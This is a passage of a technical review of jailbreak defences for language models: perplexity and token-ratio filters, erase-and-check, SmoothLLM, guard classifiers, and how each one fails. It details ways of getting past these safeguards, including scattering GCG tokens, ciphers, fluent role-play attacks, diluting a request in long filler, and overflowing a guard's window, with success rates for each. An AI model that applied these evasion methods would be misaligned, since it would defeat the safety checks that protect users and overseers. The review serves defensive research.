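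The rate also depends on the model that calculates the score. When Jain and colleagues ran their windowed filter on the same harmless instructions, it flagged about 15% with Vicuna and 2.5% with ChatGLM. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) argues that perplexities from different language models are generally not comparable. A company that uses a threshold of 1,000 with GPT-2 therefore has to choose a new threshold if it changes its scoring model.

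Scanning every position makes false alarms more likely in long documents. A 2,000-token document contains 200 separate ten-token chunks, and one strange chunk is enough to flag the whole document. That chunk might be just a link, a formula or a line of code. If each harmless chunk had a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, the filter would flag about 18% of harmless documents of this length. Raising the threshold for long documents would reduce the false alarms, but the filter would then miss some strings that it would have caught in a short prompt.

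One response is to measure surprise relative to what the model expected. The LessWrong post does this by subtracting entropy from surprisal, since an unlikely word matters less where many continuations were plausible. In its examples, ordinary tokens scored around zero or slightly below, while tokens in adversarial strings scored well above zero. The post didn't measure how often this method would catch attacks or flag harmless prompts. Its adversarial examples were also all unreadable strings, so the method may do little against fluent attacks.

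Jain and colleagues suggested another response, which is to pass flagged prompts to a second defence. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried this on a stream of 17,297 prompts that contained 724 attacks, with their running total as the first stage and Llama Guard as the second. In one setting, this avoided 42% of the calls to Llama Guard with no loss in their overall measure of accuracy. However, prompts that pass the first stage never reach Llama Guard, so an attack that the first stage misses gets through even if Llama Guard would have detected it.

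A separate scoring model also adds delay. NVIDIA tested a larger version of GPT-2 and measured an average of 115 milliseconds per prompt on a GPU and about two seconds on a CPU. A company that runs its own chat model can avoid most of this delay because the model already computes the necessary probabilities as it processes the prompt.

### Counting characters instead of measuring surprise

Checking how a prompt splits into tokens takes less computation than measuring its perplexity. The tokeniser, the software that does the splitting, usually gives a common word its own token but breaks unfamiliar sequences of letters into short pieces. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses this difference to detect ciphers and encodings, which attackers can use to hide a harmful request from a filter while the language model can still decode it. The method divides the number of characters in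 a prompt by the number of tokens and flags the prompt if the result is low.

In one example, GPT-4o's tokeniser split 613 characters of English into 128 tokens, or about 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher shifted every letter three places in the alphabet, the same passage took 294 tokens, or about 2.1 characters each. The best threshold for that tokeniser was 2.92 characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan applied five kinds of disguise, including reversed text and Base64, to about 20,000 English prompts. With each of four tokenisers, the filter separated disguised from ordinary prompts with at least 99.7% accuracy. They appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts, so accuracy on new text could be lower, but the gap between the two groups was very wide.

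The filter needs no language model and adds almost no computation, because the software has to split the prompt into tokens anyway. In the same experiments, perplexity alone did not clearly separate the two groups. But the ratio also drops sharply for Chinese and Arabic, so ordinary text in those languages can look like a cipher. Zychlinski and Kainan add a second tokeniser to recognise such text, but they don't test disguised text in those scripts.

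Average characters per token has the same dilution problem as whole-prompt perplexity. If a prompt contains 20 cipher tokens averaging 2.1 characters and 180 ordinary tokens averaging 4.8, the overall average is 4.5, far above the threshold. For mixed prompts, Zychlinski and Kainan propose a sliding window, which they illustrate with a five-token example. This would make the method independent of position for any disguised passage long enough to fill the window. They report no detection or false-positive rates for this version.

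The main results cover neither GCG strings nor fluent attacks. Counting characters per token ignores word order, so a string of common words in an absurd sequence could have a normal ratio and a very high perplexity. A fluent jailbreak would normally pass this filter too, wherever it appears in the prompt, because its words are ordinary and the tokeniser splits them as usual.

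## What do defences that erase or scramble text guarantee?

In 2023, two teams published defences with a certificate, a proof that the defence works against every attack meeting stated conditions. The certificate for erase-and-check covers every adversarial string up to a chosen length, in a chosen placement. SmoothLLM's certificate applies only to strings that stop working once enough of their characters have changed. An attacker can avoid both certificates by breaking their conditions. Researchers have since tested doing this by spreading the string through the request and by writing the whole attack in ordinary language.

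### How erase-and-check works

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, a defence that uses a guard model as its safety filter. The defence first runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on every version it can make by deleting up to *d* tokens in the ways its mode allows. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version.

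Suffix mode deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to the last *d*. Insertion mode deletes each unbroken block of up to *d* tokens in turn, wherever it sits. Infusion mode deletes each combination of up to *d* tokens in turn, including tokens that are far apart.

Take a request of four tokens, R1 to R4, and an adversarial string of two tokens, S1 and S2:

| Prompt | Deletion that restores the request | Modes that try this deletion |
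|---|---|---|
| R1 R2 R3 R4 S1 S2 | Last two tokens | Suffix, insertion, infusion |
| S1 S2 R1 R2 R3 R4 | First two tokens | Insertion, infusion |
| R1 R2 S1 S2 R3 R4 | Middle two tokens | Insertion, infusion |
| S1 R1 R2 S2 R3 R4 | First and fourth tokens | Infusion |

The proof follows from this table. Let *P* be a harmful request and let *P* + *S* be the same request with a string of at most *d* tokens added, in a placement that the mode covers. Then

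Pr[erase-and-check flags *P* + *S*] ≥ Pr[the filter flags *P*]

One of the deletions removes exactly *S* and leaves *P*. If the filter flags *P*, the defence blocks the prompt, because one flagged version is enough. This holds whatever tokens *S* contains and however the attacker found them, including by search methods not yet invented.

It also means that a tester can calculate the guarantee without running any attacks. Kumar and colleagues only had to measure how often the filter recognised plain harmful requests. Llama 2, prompted to act as a filter, recognised 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, recognised all 120 requests kept for testing. Those two figures are the certified detection rates for every string within the budget. The protection is substantial, because without it a 12-token suffix found by GCG cut the DistilBERT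 filter's detection rate to zero.

### When the condition fails

Suppose a company runs suffix mode with a budget of 20 tokens, and an attacker puts a 20-token string in front of the request. Deleting from the end removes the request and keeps the string, so the filter never checks the request alone. The theorem is still true, but it covers only strings at the end, so it gives no lower limit on detection in this case. The filter might still detect the request, or it might miss every such attack. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, describe a certificate in this case as silent.

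The same happens if the suffix has 21 tokens, or if the attacker changes the request's own words. Erase-and-check can undo additions, but it can't restore words that the attacker has replaced, and Kumar and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. The 92% was also measured on AdvBench's short, blunt requests. If the filter recognises fewer requests of another kind, its certified rate for that kind is lower. A buyer who reads "92% certified" as "stops 92% of jailbreaks" therefore overlooks the conditions on the string's length, its placement and the kind of request.

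### The cost of covering every placement

Choosing infusion mode would remove the condition on placement, but the number of checks grows very quickly. For a prompt of 100 tokens, including the string, and a budget of 20:

| What the defence deletes | Number of deletions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens from the end | 20 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 1,810 |
| Two separate blocks of up to 20 tokens each | About 1.3 million |
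| Any 20 tokens | About 5 × 10²⁰ |

The second figure is the sum 100 + 99 + … + 81, because there are 100 blocks of one token, 99 blocks of two, and so on down to 81 blocks of 20. The last figure counts only combinations of exactly 20 tokens, and smaller combinations would add more. At a million checks a second, checking just the 20-token combinations would take about 17 million years.

Kumar and colleagues' timings show the same growth on a small scale. With DistilBERT on one data-centre GPU, insertion mode took 0.3 seconds per prompt for a budget of 30 tokens, while infusion mode took 28 seconds for a budget of only six tokens. The prompts were harmless and averaged about 14 tokens, a length that gives 105 blocks however large the budget. A 100-token prompt has 17 times as many within a budget of 20, and a retrieved web page would have far more.

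More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm, since a single flag blocks the prompt. For example, deleting three words from the harmless prompt "Explain why nobody should [HARMFUL ACT]" leaves "Explain [HARMFUL ACT]". Llama 2's accuracy on harmless prompts was 97% in suffix mode with a budget of 20 tokens. Its accuracy fell faster in insertion mode as the budget grew, and the researchers tested budgets only up to 12 tokens in that mode. DistilBERT passed 98% of harmless prompts in insertion mode with a budget of 30, probably because the researchers had trained it on shortened harmless prompts as well as whole ones. They didn't test it on long documents.

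Blocking a prompt only if the filter flagged most of the versions would reduce false alarms, but Kumar and colleagues show that it would also greatly weaken the certificate. In suffix mode with a budget of 20, a majority rule could certify suffixes of at most 10 tokens, because part of a longer suffix would remain in more than half of the versions.

Erase-and-check also has faster versions, but they have no certificate. One checks a random 30% of the deletions and caught over 90% of prompts with GCG suffixes. Another, a greedy version, repeatedly deletes whichever token most raises the filter's harmfulness score, and it caught over 94% after nine rounds. The greedy version needs fewer than 900 checks for a 100-token prompt. It doesn't assume where the adversarial text is, which makes it attractive against scattered strings, but both versions were tested only on suffixes.

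A designer who wants both the certificate and a quick answer has reason to choose suffix mode, because insertion mode takes about 90 times as much computation in the example above and infusion mode is feasible only for a handful of tokens. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens, and they included infusion mode in case one appeared.

### Scrambling the prompt and taking a vote

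*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on a different weakness of adversarial strings. Changing a few characters in a GCG suffix usually stops it working, whereas a person's request remains understandable with the same number of typing errors.

SmoothLLM makes *N* copies of the prompt and randomly changes *q*% of the characters in each. It can insert new characters, swap existing characters for random ones, or overwrite one continuous patch. The model answers every copy, and a judge program marks each reply as jailbroken or not. If more than half are jailbroken, the system returns one of them; otherwise it returns one of the others. The scrambling covers the whole prompt, so the defence doesn't have to locate the adversarial string or detect whether there is one.

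The certificate requires the string to be *k*-unstable. This means that the jailbreak fails whenever at least *k* of the string's characters have changed, and succeeds whenever fewer have. Let α be the probability that one scrambled copy does not produce a jailbreak. The probability that the vote stops the attack is then

DSP = Σ C(*N*, *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = ⌈*N*/2⌉ to *N*

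DSP stands for defence success probability, and C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. The formula gives the probability that at least half of the copies are safe. With ten copies, the vote turns an α of 80% into a DSP of 99.4%, and an α of 20% into a DSP of 3.3%.

For swaps, α is the chance that at least *k* of the changed characters fall inside the string. A small difference in the settings can make the certificate nearly useless. In Robey and colleagues' Llama 2 tests, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the string. Suppose the attack fails once eight of those 95 are changed. If SmoothLLM swaps 10% of the prompt's characters, it makes 16 changes. At least eight of them hit the string in about 79% of copies, and a vote of ten copies stops the attack about 99% of the time. At 5%, it makes only eight changes, and all eight hit the string in under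 1% of copies, so the vote almost never stops the attack.

Robey and colleagues state the proof for suffixes, but the calculation for swaps depends only on how many of the prompt's characters belong to the adversarial string, because every character is equally likely to change. The result would be the same for a prefix or a scattered string of the same total length, if that string were just as fragile. The definition of fragility covers changes to the string only, with the request left intact. SmoothLLM scrambles both, so the proof assumes that damage to the request never helps the attacker.

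In the original tests, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to Llama 2. SmoothLLM with swaps and more than six copies reduced both rates to below 1%. Robey and colleagues also optimised strings against an approximation of SmoothLLM, but this adaptive attack did no better than ordinary GCG. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, an attack that uses a second language model to keep rewording the request in fluent text. It only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

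SmoothLLM needs *N* replies for every prompt and makes answers to harmless prompts worse. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues could avoid much of this loss by answering the original prompt whenever most replies to the altered copies were safe. Heavy scrambling also made jailbreak counts less reliable, because models sometimes replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and some judges counted that as a jailbreak.

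### How quickly does an altered string stop working?

A *k*-unstable string would work normally up to *k* − 1 changes and then never work again. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, looked for this sudden drop on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found a gradual decline instead. For GCG strings on Llama 2 with random swaps, they fitted the curve

ASR(*k*) ≈ 0.292 e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013

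This gives a success rate of about 30% with no changes, 4% after six and 2% after ten, and the rate never falls below 1.3%. Overwriting a continuous patch reduced success more slowly, to about 10% after ten changes. Success generally declined more slowly for PAIR attacks than for GCG and levelled off at a higher rate, which fits the idea that PAIR attacks work through meaning rather than an exact sequence of characters.

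Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore propose a weaker condition: after at least *k* changes to the string, the jailbreak succeeds with a probability of at most ε. The lower limit on α becomes (1 − ε) times the chance that at least *k* changes hit the string. In their example, a 240-character prompt contains a 100-character string, SmoothLLM makes 24 swaps, *k* is 6 and ε is 5%. At least six swaps hit the string about 98% of the time, so α is at least 93%. A vote of ten copies raises the guarantee above 99.9%.

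That last step is weaker than it looks because the formula needs an ε for the particular string under attack, whereas the fitted curve averages over many strings. Suppose that 5% of strings survive almost any scrambling and the rest never do. The average is still 5%, but taking a vote wouldn't stop the strings that survive, so the true protection would be about 95% rather than 99.9%. An attacker who found one of those strings could also reuse it.

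The guarantee also depends on an ε estimated by fitting a curve to the attacks that the researchers measured. Erase-and-check's proof, by contrast, covers any string of the right length and placement, including ones designed to defeat it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that users must refit the curve for each combination of model and attack, and they tested only models of seven billion parameters.

### Spreading the string through the request

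*SlotGCG* turned infusion mode's hypothetical attack into a real one by optimising tokens spread through the prompt. Without any defence, spreading the tokens raised plain GCG's success rate from 52% to 80% on the smaller Llama 2 model and from 56% to 82% on Llama 3.1, but left it at 86% on Mistral and 68% on Qwen2.5.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with defences in place, on 50 AdvBench requests. They checked the successes by hand, and each request counts for two percentage points:

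| Defence | GCG string at the end | GCG tokens spread through the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check, suffix mode | 0% | 52% |
| Erase-and-check, infusion mode | 24% | 70% |
| SmoothLLM, swap | 44% | 86% |
| SmoothLLM, insert | 22% | 76% |
| SmoothLLM, patch | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16% | 16% |

The first row is what we would expect from the theorem. The defence could delete up to 20 tokens from the end, enough to remove a whole GCG suffix and leave only the request. Once the attacker spreads those tokens out, no deletion from the end restores the request, so the certificate gives no guarantee. Success rates for three improved versions of GCG also rose, from 0% to between 56% and 66%.

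The 70% in the infusion row shows that a scaled-down imitation of infusion mode doesn't work. It doesn't contradict the certificate for the full version, which is supposed to cover scattered tokens but would take too much computation to run at this length. The researchers let the defence delete only two tokens at a time, while an attack has 20. They also sampled only 20 deletion patterns per prompt, although a prompt of 36 tokens has 630 possible pairs. A defence with these settings could never recover the original request, even from a plain suffix, which explains why ordinary GCG already succeeded 24% of the time.

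SmoothLLM's swap version let through 44% of ordinary GCG attacks, while Robey and colleagues had reported less than 1%, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The 44% result came from weaker defence settings, with 5% of characters changed and only six copies. The attack was also stronger, because the researchers kept SmoothLLM in place during the search and continued after each blocked attempt, for up to 500 steps. SmoothLLM's changes are random, so each new attempt may also have given the attacker another chance to win the vote by luck. Robey and colleagues' adaptive attack used an approximation of the defence, which may have given the search a poorer signal.

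Both columns used the same defence settings, so those settings don't explain the gap between 44% and 86%. Spreading the tokens out doesn't make swaps less likely to hit them, as the arithmetic above shows. Either the scattered tokens were harder to disable, or the attack was stronger to begin with. *SlotGCG* argues for the first explanation, suggesting that when scrambling damages some tokens, others elsewhere in the prompt can compensate. It doesn't test this directly, for instance by changing the same number of characters in both kinds of string and comparing how quickly each stops working. The attack's higher success rates on undefended Llama models suggest that its strength explains at least part of the gap.

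The last two rows show that spreading the tokens isn't a general way around filters. The perplexity filter blocked every attack in both placements, and Llama Guard 3 let through 16% in both. With the improved versions of GCG, Llama Guard's figure rose by two to eight percentage points, or one to four requests out of 50. The large effect of spreading the string was on the defences designed to remove or damage it.

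### Attacks with no string to remove

A jailbreak can be a role-play scenario or hypothetical question that embeds the harmful request in ordinary sentences, with no adversarial string. Pratap and colleagues audited six defences against such fluent attacks. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before looking at the results, they wrote down the assumption behind each defence and what the data should show if it failed.

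The audit produced 13,800 records, including repeated runs with different settings and 6,000 conversations for a separate test. The table gives attack success rates for the single-prompt attacks, on average and for the two models that were vulnerable without a defence:

| Defence | Mean of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.33% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.17% | 38% | 49% |
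| Erase-and-check, suffix mode | 13.16% | 20% | 43% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 10.66% | 36% | 28% |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.00% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.53% | 11% | 52% |

Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the tokens and asks the model to fill the gaps, while semantic smoothing rewrites the prompt in several ways that preserve its meaning. Both then take a vote over seven versions. Pratap and colleagues point out that these methods are badly suited to fluent attacks. A faithful rewrite preserves any harm that lies in the prompt's meaning, and a model filling the gaps in a role-play jailbreak would most naturally restore it.

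Erase-and-check gave the same mean success rate, 13.16%, whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. At 50%, it removed 198 tokens on average. Deeper deletion should help against a long suffix once it reaches the start of the suffix. The researchers had predicted no change here because the intent of a fluent attack runs through the whole prompt, leaving no separate string to delete.

The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records, as expected for fluent text. Pratap and colleagues also split harmful goals across four-turn conversations and had a monitor check the conversation after each turn. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a jailbreak, and the monitor flagged only 306 of those, about 12%. It also flagged 15% of the conversations that did not end in a jailbreak. The audit counts these as false positives, but they came from the same attack runs, so many may have been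 correct warnings about attacks that failed.

### How much can the audit prove?

Even with no defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts. A defence could not improve on that, so the averages mostly reflect the results for Phi-4 and Granite. They are weak evidence of how much a defence would help a typical vulnerable model.

SmoothLLM seemed to make Phi-4 less safe, with the attack success rate rising from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random errors in the text weaken a refusal that was already borderline. The majority vote might also contribute, because it can amplify an attack that usually works. If a prompt jailbreaks the model on 70% of tries, there is an 85% chance that more than half of ten replies are jailbroken. Or the judge may have misread some confused replies, the problem Robey and colleagues had described.

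The rise could also be chance. The test gave a *p*-value of about 0.03, meaning that a difference this large would appear about 3% of the time if SmoothLLM had no effect. But this was the largest increase among 30 combinations of model and defence, and the researchers didn't correct for that number. A simple correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 30, which gives 0.0017, well below 0.03. The fall on Granite from 56% to 28% under self-denoised smoothing does pass the stricter threshold, so the audit's strongest statistical evidence about a single defence on a single model is that the defence helped.

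Other figures suggest noise or an unreported difference in procedure. A filter that only blocks prompts can't create jailbreaks, yet the attack success rate rose from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1 under erase-and-check, and from 0% to 5% on Gemma 4 under the perplexity detector, which never flagged a prompt. If the audit generated new replies for each condition, some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. In that case, differences of a few points elsewhere in the table are weak evidence of a defence's effect.

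Several of the defences in the audit also differ from the originals. Kumar and colleagues' suffix mode tries every deletion from one token up to the budget, whereas the audit tried only three depths. The audit also reports 283 records in which every shortened version was unsafe, and counts 91 of them as jailbreaks that the defence missed. Under Kumar and colleagues' rule, one flagged version is enough to block a prompt, so these should have been the easiest to stop. The perplexity detector compared token ratios, unlike Alon and Kamfonas's trained classifier. Pratap and colleagues had to choose their own method of adding up evidence across turns for the conversation monitor. The monitor's 12% detection rate therefore applies to their version, and isn't a direct replication of the 93% success rate its creators reported on a different set of attacks.

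These problems make the audit a poor guide to how much each defence helps or harms. They matter less for the argument about the certificates, which doesn't rest on the measured rates. Erase-and-check's theorem covers a plain harmful request with 20 tokens added, so it doesn't apply to a role-play jailbreak of 400 tokens. There is also no reason to expect the jailbreak to fail after eight typing errors, as SmoothLLM's theorem would require. Either defence may still stop some of these attacks, but only when the filter recognises the harm in the prompt or the model refuses a scrambled copy.

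## Does a classifier that judges meaning read the whole prompt equally well?

An intent classifier usually works wherever an adversarial string is placed around a short request, but it can miss the request itself in a long prompt. How often this happens depends on how much harmless text surrounds the request and, for many classifiers, on its position in that text. Other requests get through because the classifier misjudges their intent, regardless of their position.

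### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Most current intent classifiers are language models with extra training. Software inserts the user's prompt into the guard model's own chat template, often beside a written policy that lists categories of harm. The template ends where the guard has to answer. At that last token, the guard computes a score, or logit, for every token it could produce next, and the verdict depends on two of them:

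margin = logit("unsafe") − logit("safe")

A positive margin means the verdict is "unsafe". If "safe" and "unsafe" are the only answers counted, the probability of "unsafe" is 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)), so a margin of 2 gives 88% and a margin of −1 gives 27%. Some guards use a different pair of words, such as "yes" and "no", and a few write out their reasoning before the verdict.

What a guard treats as unsafe depends on its training examples. Astroware AI tried to make its open guard model, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), respond to intent and not just vocabulary. It wrote a policy with 2,940 subcategories and, for each harmful one, also generated harmless prompts on the same topic with the same alarming words. A guard that only recognised the words would get one prompt in each pair wrong. Across seven test collections, the smaller version of the model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3%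 of harmless ones.

Judging meaning should help against a moved string because [REQUEST] stays readable wherever [STRING] sits. In the *SlotGCG* tests, spreading out plain GCG's tokens made no difference to Llama Guard 3, but those prompts were short, with little beyond one request and about 20 added tokens. A real prompt may also contain a report, a web page or a long conversation.

### A harmful request in a long text

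Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested how 13 guard models perform as the harmless text grows, running two of them at two levels of strictness. They took samples labelled safe or unsafe from 17 test collections and surrounded each one with Wikipedia passages, varying the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. For six of these models, the table shows the share of harmful samples each one caught.

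| Guard model | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 84% | 81% | 69% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 87% | 50% |
| GuardReasoner | 88% | 63% | 45% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 88% | 80% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 26% | 15% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 14% | 0.1% |

Detection fell by an average of 50 percentage points across all 15 configurations. Accuracy on harmless samples hardly changed on average, so the usual error was to call a harmful text safe. GuardReasoner lost about half of its detections, even though it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. At the longest length, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs contained no usable verdict, and the researchers counted these as wrong. A filter that blocks whenever it gets no verdict would stop the attacks among these cases, but it would also block many harmless documents.

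As a prompt grows, the guard has more text to process and the harmful part makes up a smaller share of it. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues ran a control in which harmful text filled the whole input at every length. Detection fell from 85% to 68% in the control, and from 76% to 25% when Wikipedia text filled the space. Most of the loss therefore comes from dilution, which also affects perplexity averaged over a whole prompt.

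In six guards the researchers examined, the share of the last token's attention going to the harmful sample fell by a factor of three to five from the shortest length to the longest. The margin of "unsafe" over "safe" also shrank, in some cases to below zero.

Two interventions suggest that this is part of the cause. On texts of 8,192 words or more, hiding the filler raised detection from 48% to 70%. Making selected parts of the network attend more to the harmful sample also raised detection, but by at most six points. When the researchers hid the harmful sample instead and left an equal amount of filler visible, the guards still answered "unsafe" 24% of the time. Some of their correct verdicts on long texts may therefore have depended little on the harmful passage.

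### The best position differs between guards

Chen and colleagues also placed the samples at five positions in the text. In 256-word prompts, the guards caught harmful samples at the start or end about seven percentage points more often than those in between. At 16,384 words, the gap was 31 points. At 32,768 words, detection at the end fell from 55% to 31%, and that position lost much of its advantage.

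Individual guards differed widely from these averages. In texts of 8,192 and 16,384 words, three guards, including GuardReasoner, scored roughly 40 points lower on samples in the middle than on samples at the ends. Position had much less effect on PolyGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, which caught most samples anywhere. It also had little effect on WildGuard and ShieldGemma, but only because they missed nearly everything. A tester who looks only at the difference between positions could confuse guards that catch most samples with guards that miss nearly all of them.

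General-purpose models show a different pattern. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave models numbered sentences and asked them to list the harmful ones. In 1,500-token prompts, Llama 3 did best when the harmful sentences were at the beginning and worst when they were at the end. Placing them at the end may not have helped because the model had to list every harmful sentence rather than give one verdict.

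### Scoring the text instead of one verdict

A guard doesn't have to base its verdict on a single token. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built LLaDA-Guard from a diffusion language model. Such a model learns to fill in hidden tokens using the words on both sides, whereas most language models predict text from left to right. To judge a prompt, LLaDA-Guard hides a random 15% of its tokens and measures how well it can restore them, first with the label "unsafe" attached and then with "safe". It does this three times for each label and compares the averages:

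score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

A positive score means the text is more predictable under the label "unsafe" than under "safe". Harmless filler should be about equally predictable under both labels, so its contributions to the score should roughly cancel out. In principle, adding filler makes the score noisier but doesn't push it steadily towards "safe".

Lek and colleagues tested this by putting the decisive harmful cue at the start, in the middle or at the end of a prompt, and adding increasing amounts of harmless filler. They compared LLaDA-Guard with left-to-right guards from six families: Llama Guard, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and NemoGuard. They scored each guard by F1, which combines the share of harmful texts that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Several left-to-right guards scored much lower when the cue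 came early in a long prompt, while LLaDA-Guard stayed close to its peak score at every position.

The researchers plotted each guard's results relative to its own best F1, so the curves show how much a guard's F1 changes with position, not how high it is. On six ordinary test collections, LLaDA-Guard's average F1 was 84.9, almost equal to WildGuard's 84.8. Its advantage in the position test was therefore mainly consistency.

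It is not clear why these guards had trouble with an early cue, even though Chen and colleagues found the start to be one of the best positions. A short cue may be easier to miss than a complete harmful sample, or the different filler may have mattered. Neither study tests these explanations.

It is also uncertain why LLaDA-Guard is steady, because it differs from the other guards in two ways. It uses context from both directions, and it scores the text itself instead of a verdict. Lek and colleagues tested the second difference by having the same model predict a verdict directly, which lowered its F1 on all five collections they used. These were ordinary benchmarks, not prompts with a moved cue, so the result doesn't establish what protected the guard against changes of position. The method also needs six scoring passes per prompt, where a standard guard typically needs one. Lek and colleagues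 caution that their results don't guarantee robustness to adaptive attacks.

A second test checked whether guards judge the right part of a conversation. Lek and colleagues took 250 safe replies and attached each one first to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe prompt. The guard had to judge only the reply, so its verdict should have stayed the same. But the share of replies judged unsafe rose by 42 points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. It rose by six points for LLaDA-Guard and by close to zero for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which have separate templates for judging prompts and replies. A guard that rarely flags anything would also do well on this test, so a small rise is a good sign only if the guard also catches harmful replies.

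Moving the phrase "credit card details" within a request reversed some guards' verdicts. When the researchers revealed prompts a tenth at a time, guards that read left to right often raised their estimate of harm from low to near certain as soon as one alarming phrase appeared. A guard that reacts so strongly to one phrase may be giving too little weight to the rest of the request.

### The protected model has weak positions too

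Position also affects how the model behind the filter responds. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, asked models to do ordinary tasks, such as translation, on harmful text supplied by the user. To test position, they used inputs of five passages of about 100 tokens each, one of them hateful. They moved the hateful passage from first place to fifth, and human annotators judged whether the translation was harmful.

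Llama 3 had its highest rate of harmful responses, 80%, when the passage was in third place. Llama 2 had its highest rate, 51%, when the passage was in fourth place. Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo gave the fewest harmful responses when the passage came last. These chat models were sensitive to position even in inputs of about 500 tokens, whereas the guards in *LongGuard* showed only a small position effect in short texts.

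Chu and colleagues checked the responses and found that Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo appeared safer when the hateful passage was in the middle because they left it out of the translation. A tester who counted only harmful outputs would have mistaken these omissions for caution.

The researchers also told six models to check the text for safety before translating it. The share of harmful responses fell below 5% for five of them, and from 100% to 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models could often recognise the harm, but they did not reliably act on it while carrying out another task.

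Chu and colleagues then tested four filters in front of these and other models. They placed each of 94 hateful texts second in a sequence of four passages, with harmless news text in the other three. The results with Qwen3 behind the filter are the most informative, because Qwen3 translated almost everything that reached it. The table shows how often a harmful translation came out.

| Filter in front of Qwen3 | Hateful text alone | With news passages, checked as a whole | With news passages, checked in chunks of up to 300 words |
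|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5% | 94% | 34% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0% | 98% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 79% | 3% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0% | 5% | 1% |

Llama Guard 3 recognised every text on its own but missed most of them when they were placed among roughly 1,000 words of news. Checking the prompt in smaller pieces caught nearly all of the missed texts. The comparison favours OpenAI's filter because Chu and colleagues built their collection from texts that the Moderation API had already flagged. This guaranteed the API's score of 0% in the first column and may have helped it in the other two.

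### When the guard and the model receive different text

Some guards can't process the whole prompt at once. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many small guards have a window of 512 tokens, while GPT-5.1 accepts 400,000. If the software cuts the prompt to fit the guard but sends all of it to the model, some text goes unchecked. That text is at the end if the software keeps the first 512 tokens, at the beginning if it keeps the last 512, and in the middle if it keeps some of each.

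The usual alternative is to divide the prompt into windows, score each one separately and block the prompt if any window looks unsafe. A boundary may then split a request in two, so some systems use overlapping windows. If each window holds *W* tokens and a new one starts every *s* tokens, any passage of up to *W* − *s* + 1 tokens fits inside at least one window. For 512-token windows that start every 256 tokens, that maximum is 257 tokens.

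Windows also reduce dilution. On 32,768-word inputs, Chen and colleagues raised the average F1 of six guards from 40 to 77 by checking the text in 128-word chunks. On 256-word inputs, checking the whole text worked slightly better, perhaps because chunking separated a request from its context. Chunking adds considerable computation because a 32,768-word input needs 256 checks, each with its own copy of the guard's template. More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. For PolyGuard, which already handled long texts well, choosing the chunk size by input length brought no overall gain.

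Checking a prompt in separate windows can miss a harmful instruction even when the windows overlap. Zhou and colleagues found that guards can approve every window of a long prompt while the model, which processes the whole prompt, still recovers the instruction. A guard that can read the whole input at once may have a different weakness. In *Overflip*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that five of nine lightweight guards changed some verdicts from malicious to harmless as inputs grew longer, even though the intent was unchanged.

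A defender therefore has to make sure that the guard checks everything the model will receive, including retrieved documents and earlier turns of the conversation. If that is too much text for the guard, the application can reject the input or send the model only the part that the guard checked. If the guard reads the prompt in separate windows, a guard that can process the full prompt should check it as well. Windows make a short harmful passage easier to find, and the full check may catch intent that no single window contains. A known harmful request should get the same verdict wherever it appears and however much harmless text surrounds it. The system also needs a safe default for when the guard returns no verdict.

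### Missing a request or misjudging it

Better coverage only helps if the guard can recognise the request, which a tester can check by submitting the request alone. If the guard flags it alone but misses it in a longer prompt, the longer prompt is causing the miss, and splitting the prompt into windows or using a more consistent guard may fix it. If the guard misses the request even when it is alone, it is failing to recognise the request itself, and changing where the request appears would not help.

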